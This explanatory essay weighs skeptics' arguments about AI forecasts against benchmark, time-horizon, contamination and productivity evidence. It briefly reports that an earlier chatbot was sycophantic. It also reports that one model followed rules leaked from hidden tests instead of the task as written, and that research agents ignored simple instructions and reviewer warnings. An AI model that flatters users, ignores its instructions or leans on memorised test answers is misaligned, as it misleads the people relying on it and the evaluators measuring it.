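# Arguments that AI forecasts overcorrect into hype

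## What do the skeptics claim, and which forecasts do they dispute?

An AI forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do or how they will change the economy and society, usually with a date or probability so that it can be checked against events. AI has repeatedly progressed faster than forecast, and many forecasters have responded by moving their predictions earlier. Some skeptics think these forecasters have now overcorrected. The best known are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have less in common with Marcus than the label "skeptic" suggests.

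To show that AI forecasts have overcorrected, a critic has to show that earlier forecasts were too low, that forecasters raised them in response, and that the new forecasts then proved too high. Nobody can show the last part until the forecast dates arrive, so for now much of the argument is about present evidence. A missed promise from a chief executive who has always promised too much is not an overcorrection, and it is weak evidence about forecasters who used to be cautious.

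One such promise came in January 2025 from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote that he was "now confident we know how to build AGI", or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work" (quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, 2025). According to IEEE Spectrum (2025), Altman also named 2025 as the year when AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would "materially change the output of companies". That forecast has a date, but fair-minded people could disagree about whether companies' output had changed materially.

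### Benchmarks and time horizons

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do often start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. One example is the bar exam, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this result in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

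A percentile on a law exam is hard to extrapolate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted a scale with familiar units, and in March 2025 its researchers Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI models on the same ones. For each model they then fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a human. The curve has roughly this form:

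p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, reached about 50 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

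A model's time horizon is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or do any job that takes a person two hours. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can check whether the model succeeded. The two hours are also closer to the time a new hire would need than to the time someone who already knows the project would need. A model with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on each two-hour task, either. GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

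Still, forecasts in these units can be checked against events. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the longest horizon would be at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because progress had perhaps sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Seven weeks later, after a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

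### Three claims that often travel together

Skeptics of AI forecasts make at least three different claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Some skeptics claim that models are less able than their test scores indicate, for instance because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in a model's training data. If they are right, forecasters who extrapolate from past scores are using a trend that is too steep.

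Limited usefulness is the claim that a model's score can be legitimate and still overstate how much the model helps in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about GPT-4's bar exam result. They argued that the exam puts too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on the skills of a practicing lawyer, which are harder to test. METR's staff hold a similar view. In their report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, they wrote that earlier agents had solved hour-long coding problems while making catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the length of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.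 Naam still calls the real-world abilities impressive.

The claim that social effects will be slow is about what happens after a useful tool exists. Someone can accept every benchmark score, find the models a great help at work, and still expect decades to pass before economies look very different. Someone else might think contamination has inflated the scores but still expect rapid upheaval, because they believe even models weaker than their scores suggest are good enough for a lot of office work.

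Considering the skeptics' claims separately helps because evidence against one often doesn't weaken the others. A harder benchmark with new questions can help show whether measurements of AI performance are inflated, but it provides almost no evidence about how fast hospitals reorganize.

### Marcus: unreliable models and unjustified spending

Marcus mainly criticizes large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. He has warned about their limits since 2019 and argued in 2022 that "deep learning is hitting a wall", according to *‘It’s almost tragic’*, a profile in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2025). He thinks scaling, the practice of training ever larger models on more data, will never produce general intelligence because the models lack something that more data does not supply. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting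 … GPT-5*, he predicted that AI people can trust will need "genuinely new architectures" built around explicit knowledge and world models (roughly, internal representations of how things are and how they behave).

Marcus told Lichtenberg that others disagree with him because they attribute humanlike understanding to machines that produce humanlike text. As a result, he said, they think the machines are closer to solving hard problems than they are.

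His case against the investment is partly independent of all this, because competition could ruin investors even if the models worked well. In 2023 he argued that AI companies were using similar techniques on similar data, so none could keep a technical lead and price wars would consume their profits. In August 2025 he compared the $2.7 trillion valuation of nearly 500 AI startups with a rough estimate of the whole sector's revenue, about $25 billion a year. He based the estimate on OpenAI's reported revenue of $1 billion for July and the assumption that OpenAI had about half the market.

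By November 2026 Marcus had changed little of this. He wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that prices had fallen, profits "remain elusive", and the models were still unreliable and poor at following instructions. He conceded that they might be improving, though perhaps too slowly to justify trillions of dollars. Some of the post's evidence is thin. For example, he hinted that AI-written code was behind a large outage at Microsoft but didn't show that it was. He also admitted he was wrong about high valuations, which had lasted much longer than he expected. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he judged that the bubble had finally popped. Anthropic's stock market debut that week was a blockbuster.

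### Narayanan and Kapoor: transformative but normal

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades, because better methods have to become products, and people and organizations then have to change how they work to use them. They object to the label "AI skeptics", and their paper *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, a potentially superintelligent entity that determines its own future.

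Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They argue that many steps lie between a more capable model and a changed society, and that many of the slowest are outside the model. Even an AI that improved its own design would not remove those steps. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve its own design.

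They dispute forecasts of imminent transformation. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. When the team behind it asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They also dispute a prediction they attribute to AI company chiefs, that a century of progress will fit into the next few years.

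The skeptics' thesis is hard to prove wrong because their essay gives no probabilities and its timescale of "decades" is generous. They do make two narrower predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they describe the core of the thesis as a "very weak claim", almost a tautology to those who accept it, and such a weak claim takes a long time to test.

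By November 2026 they were more explicit about capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization to study the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. They wrote that they expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". They also distinguished verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, from open-ended ones, such as choosing and pursuing a research question. They agree that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid, but they see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They now accept much of the measured progress, but still argue that social effects will be slow and make a limited form of the usefulness claim.

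If someone built a perfectly reliable language model tomorrow, Marcus's central claim would collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor could carry on as before.

### GPT-5 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. Altman had raised expectations with his January post on AGI and by teasing the launch with a still from a Star Wars film. During the launch he compared using the model to talking to an expert of "legitimate PhD level", as quoted in The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed* (2025). *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) judged the model an incremental update and reported that Altman had called it "a significant step along the path to A.G.I." and "very A.G.I.-like" at a press briefing.

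Users soon found embarrassing errors. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (2025) reports that GPT-5, when asked to label a map of the United States, produced states named "New Jefst" and "Krizona". Marcus, in *GPT-5 hot take* (2025), pointed to launch-day charts whose bars did not match their numbers. Other complaints had little to do with ability. According to Read in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, some of the disappointment was about the chatbot's voice and personality, which had become less sycophantic. People who used ChatGPT for emotional support found the new version distant and protested until OpenAI brought an older model back. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch, but he did not say that progress had stalled.

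In *GPT-5* (2025), posted two days after the model's release, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and he thought AGI by 2027 looked increasingly unlikely. As press coverage grew more skeptical, he wrote in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* (2025) of his "immense satisfaction" that The New Yorker had come to agree with him. He told Lichtenberg that he was "someone who foresaw the problems and was correct about them".

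In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had stopped producing the large gains of earlier years. He argued that companies had turned to post-training, which tunes a model they have already built, and that this raised scores on particular benchmarks without the earlier large improvements in practical ability.

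METR's measurements do not fit the claim that AI progress has stalled. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February would have given about 85 minutes by August, so GPT-5 was, if anything, above the long-run trend. These estimates are very uncertain, though. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR also said that capabilities may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

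Some people had hoped for, or feared, much more from GPT-5. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by that August. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. GPT-5 fell short of the eight hours those arguments had suggested, but it was roughly what people should have expected from the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5* (2025), granted that OpenAI had overhyped and botched the release, but worried that it would leave policymakers with a false impression that progress toward AGI had stopped.

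Marcus celebrated, but Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge of interest in their essay after GPT-5's launch "strange." They asked how good someone's evidence could have been if an update to one product changed their view of where AI is heading. Their case for slow effects had never depended on capabilities hitting a wall, so a weak release did not support it, and a breakthrough the next day would not have counted against it. They read GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI was putting more work into usability. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users were using them on a given day. GPT-5 chose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply.

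Later results supported their caution about reading too much into one release. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes that November, which METR described as on trend. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours, and in February 2026 Opus 4.6 reached about 12, roughly five times GPT-5's figure from six months earlier. Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was cautioning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

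None of this refutes Marcus on reliability, because a model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. GPT-5's horizon is over two hours at 50% success but only 26 minutes at 80%. But METR has found that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so reliability on tasks of a given length has been improving too.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the exponential gains had continued for some capabilities, but that work requiring judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and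 said the result did not surprise him.

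## Do benchmark scores overstate what AI can do?

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of expert-level questions from many academic disciplines. The best model at the time answered 8% of the full set correctly. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2.

The two scores are not quite comparable. Phan and colleagues discarded questions that leading models of the time could already answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the models of early 2025 lacked. But neither difference seems likely to explain most of the 66-point rise. Models now answer most of a large set of questions that they could not answer less than two years earlier. That does not mean they can do three-quarters of an expert's job, because the exam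 supplies the questions and every question has a known answer.

### Saturation

A fixed exam wears out as models improve. At saturation, the top models all score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe how this happens question by question. In their model, a question's power to separate the best models is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

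Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that all the top models get right or all get wrong doesn't help compare them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it.

In early 2025, most questions in Humanity's Last Exam were too hard to separate the models. At 74%, scores still have some room to rise, but more and more of the questions are too easy to separate them. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

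Saturation by itself hides AI progress, because once scores are close to 100%, even a much better model can gain only a point or two. Some people cite saturation as a reason to distrust AI progress, but it doesn't show that scores are inflated. The usual argument for that is contamination.

### Contamination: from exact copies to near-equivalents

The simplest form of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. Developers search for copies by looking for long strings of text that appear in both the test and the training data, but they still miss some. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They found that the data included exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo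 team has since fixed the error.

A search for matching text misses paraphrased test questions and problems with a different story but the same solution. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such equivalents "soft contamination". To find them, they turned about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They took the training texts closest to each test question and used another language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

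It is less clear that training on an equivalent solution counts as cheating. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's training data includes another function that does the same thing, but most human programmers have seen one too.

The researchers got a more worrying result when they trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, so the model had apparently become better at MuSR without becoming better at reasoning. However, Olmo 3 did little better than chance on TrueDetective before the training, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

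Those experiments used far more contamination than ordinary training would involve. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 real training examples are near-equivalents of a test question. When they mixed in rewritten MuSR questions at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points, which is a serious concern for forecasts that extrapolate from benchmark scores. But the researchers had to write the MuSR equivalents themselves because they found none in Olmo's training data, and the effect varied between benchmarks. The Olmo model they used is also small, and the leading companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run the same search on it.

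### Leaks and the Anti-Hack score

Developers pre-train a base model on a vast body of text and then adjust its behavior in post-training. The paper *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports signs of benchmark leaks at both stages.

The post-training evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks an agent's work with tests the agent cannot see. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 63 tasks, and on nine of them it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one. In a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the tests would check. Some of these cases may be educated guesses, since a musician might guess something similar, or errors by the automatic judge that counted them. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper partly replicates, is harder to dismiss.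 When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept following the rule.

To check for leaks in pre-training, the researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a new question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. They counted a test item as leaked only if a model then reproduced it in full, with its answer, and no part of it was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K.

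The paper then gives each model an Anti-Hack score, which counts every leaked item as wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and can recite 30 of them, including 28 that it got right. Its Anti-Hack score is 52% (80 minus 28). This is a lower bound because it assumes that the model would have failed all 30 recited questions if it had never seen them. That assumption is very pessimistic, because the model got 52 of the other 70 right, about 74%, and could probably have solved many of the leaked ones too. But the bound only covers leaks that the researchers detected. If the model had also seen paraphrases of the remaining questions, its real ability could be below 52%.

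ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55 under this correction, which moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's falls only from 77.95 to 76.48. ERNIE may not be the weakest, because its score without the detected leaks could be anywhere between 68.55 and 85.17. Its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%, but judging from the paper's numbers, it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite. It may be good at grade-school math, or it may have seen those problems too without the test detecting it.

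All four models come from Chinese companies that release their base models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the base versions of their leading models private, so outsiders cannot run the same test on them.

### A test with errors in both directions

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 with the help of expert engineers, and the benchmark became a standard way for companies to advertise their coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

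Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and most of these flaws made models look worse than they were. Some tests rejected correct fixes because the code did not use a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

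That comes to about 82 bad problems out of 500. A model that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't know the unstated requirements would score around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The auditors also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that they considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI concluded that further gains on SWE-bench Verified mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

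Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, cite the audit in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) as a reason to distrust benchmark evidence. They add that leading models scored about 23% on the newer SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. As they acknowledge, the newer test has longer and harder tasks, so the gap does not measure contamination. OpenAI's conclusion was about the last few points on one benchmark. It is a good reason to ignore a rise from 75% to 81%, but not to doubt that models can fix bugs.

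### Results with no answer to memorize

A model can't memorize an answer that nobody has found. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from a simple estimate. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

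Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A computer can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They also ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it as correct within a day. Aaronson noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

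*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) offers broader evidence than a single famous problem, which might be a lucky exception. It tested models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Memorized answers cannot explain that score. In several cases the graders first marked the model wrong, then found the error in the human solution. However, the problems were well defined, so the model did not have to decide what was worth calculating.

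Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people were drawing the wrong conclusions from it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician had guided the work for months. He also pointed out that Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, have no equivalent in fields such as medicine or business, where formal checking is much harder. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a spectacular result in chess that led to little elsewhere.

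Alpöge's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), partly supports Marcus. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work toward combining two ideas and found the right setting for them. But he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and had suggested a crucial step itself. His guidance is a good reason not to credit AI with the whole proof, but it gives no reason to think that Claude's part was recall.

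Marcus's complaint about the proof's length is weaker now than when he made it. He called the proof "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge. The next day Alpöge said the number had been a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the real length at about 60,000 pages. Two days after that, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17 million. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions and is writing an explanation for human readers, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His draft is 265 pages long and still takes major steps from the Lean proof without proving them, so Marcus was right that mathematicians had yet to learn much from the proof.

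His point about checking is more important. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He added that people could no longer dismiss such results as famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, because they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Forecasters had expected a proof to be years away.

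Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI does especially well when a computer can check the result, but they disagree about how much other work can be checked this way. Some AI research clearly can be. A program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, though not whether a research question was worth asking. Agents have already beaten human experts at some research tasks that a program can score.

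### Can agents do open-ended research?

Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test this part of research directly. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's main question and asked it to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The original researchers then reviewed its work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human researchers without seeing their findings.

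The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The reviewers still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgment about what would count as a publishable answer. The agents proposed promising hypotheses, some close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. They also responded unimaginatively to criticism, mostly adding caveats and carrying on when AI reviewers warned them about many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised.

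They were also bad at abandoning a failing approach. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They misjudged their resources, finishing early with more than half of the model credits unspent. They also drifted from their instructions, even simple ones such as the page limit.

The last two failures look easier to fix than the others, because a better scaffold (the software that manages an agent's work) could enforce a page limit or tell the agent to keep going. It is less clear how to give an agent good judgment. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of the original setup.

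This is still thin evidence, as the team admits. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known views could have influenced the study, and say they recruited collaborators who did not all share them. The comparison was also hard on the agents, since the human researchers had spent months on their questions and no human attempted them in six days. But the agents stopped with time and money left, so a longer deadline might not have helped much.

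The bigger problem with using the result now is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models, and the results for Opus 4.8 may not hold for them. METR's finding in November that models had designed no useful AI evaluations agrees with the shadow evaluation, but it too covers only one kind of open-ended work.

For now, the evidence fits Marcus's view of open-ended work and Yudkowsky's view of testable work. It is still unclear how much AI research can speed up through testable work alone. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but they doubt it will lead to an explosion in AI capabilities.

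### Easy questions, asked more than once

Models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

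Random errors alone could produce a drop of that size. If its errors are random, a model that is right 97% of the time will get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail.

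## Does AI make people and economies more productive?

People who use AI at work can catch many of its mistakes, but checking takes time, so a model with an excellent benchmark score might save its users little time overall. Researchers can measure the time saved by timing people on their ordinary work with and without AI.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR ran such a trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants regularly worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their own project.

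Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to build, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI. If the developers had decided for themselves, they might have used AI mainly on the tasks that suited it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

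The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them time, estimating a cut of 20%.

Screen recordings show that some of the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its results, while the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of how things were done. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

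The result applies to experts working on mature code they know well, under strict quality standards, on tasks of a few hours at most. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, which weakens the objection that most participants were new to the tool. The finding about perception may hold up longer than the 19% slowdown, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much it helps them.

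### Why the follow-up was unreliable

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the three estimates work out as follows:

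| Group | Minutes with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 119 | 102 to 139 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 82 | 62 to 109 |
| Follow-up, new developers | 96 | 85 to 109 |

Both of the later intervals include 100 minutes, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. But METR (2026) called the data unreliable, mainly because of selection effects, distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

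Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. AI would save 10 minutes on each of eight tasks and 90 minutes on each of the other two, cutting the total from 1,000 minutes to 740, or by 26%. If the developer leaves the two tasks that AI helps with most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

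METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its new estimates were probably too low, though it considered the data only very weak evidence of how much too low. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the results and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially, compared with 6% overall. That fits METR's explanation, although 12% is still modest and no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

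The 19% slowdown is a poor guide to how the tools of late 2026 affect productivity. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they find it valuable, but the developers in the original trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

For its next study, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates, published in May (METR, 2026), were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and let them do it three times as fast. The gains in value and speed can differ because people use AI for things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time without the project benefiting much. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025.

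Some evidence also suggests much larger gains among heavy users. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor added work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough, but they cover the kind of user that METR's experiment was likely to miss.

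### More code, fewer extra releases

Even a large saving on individual tasks may not produce much more software. Three studies from 2026 followed the work further.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (sets of proposed code changes). By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 to 44.

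The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise. But other things changed at the company over those months, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the effect of AI alone is a 46% increase. Two alternative methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

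Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That fits METR's finding that AI performed poorly in large, mature projects.

With more pull requests to review, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they caution that they cannot tell from their data how much the extra code accomplished.

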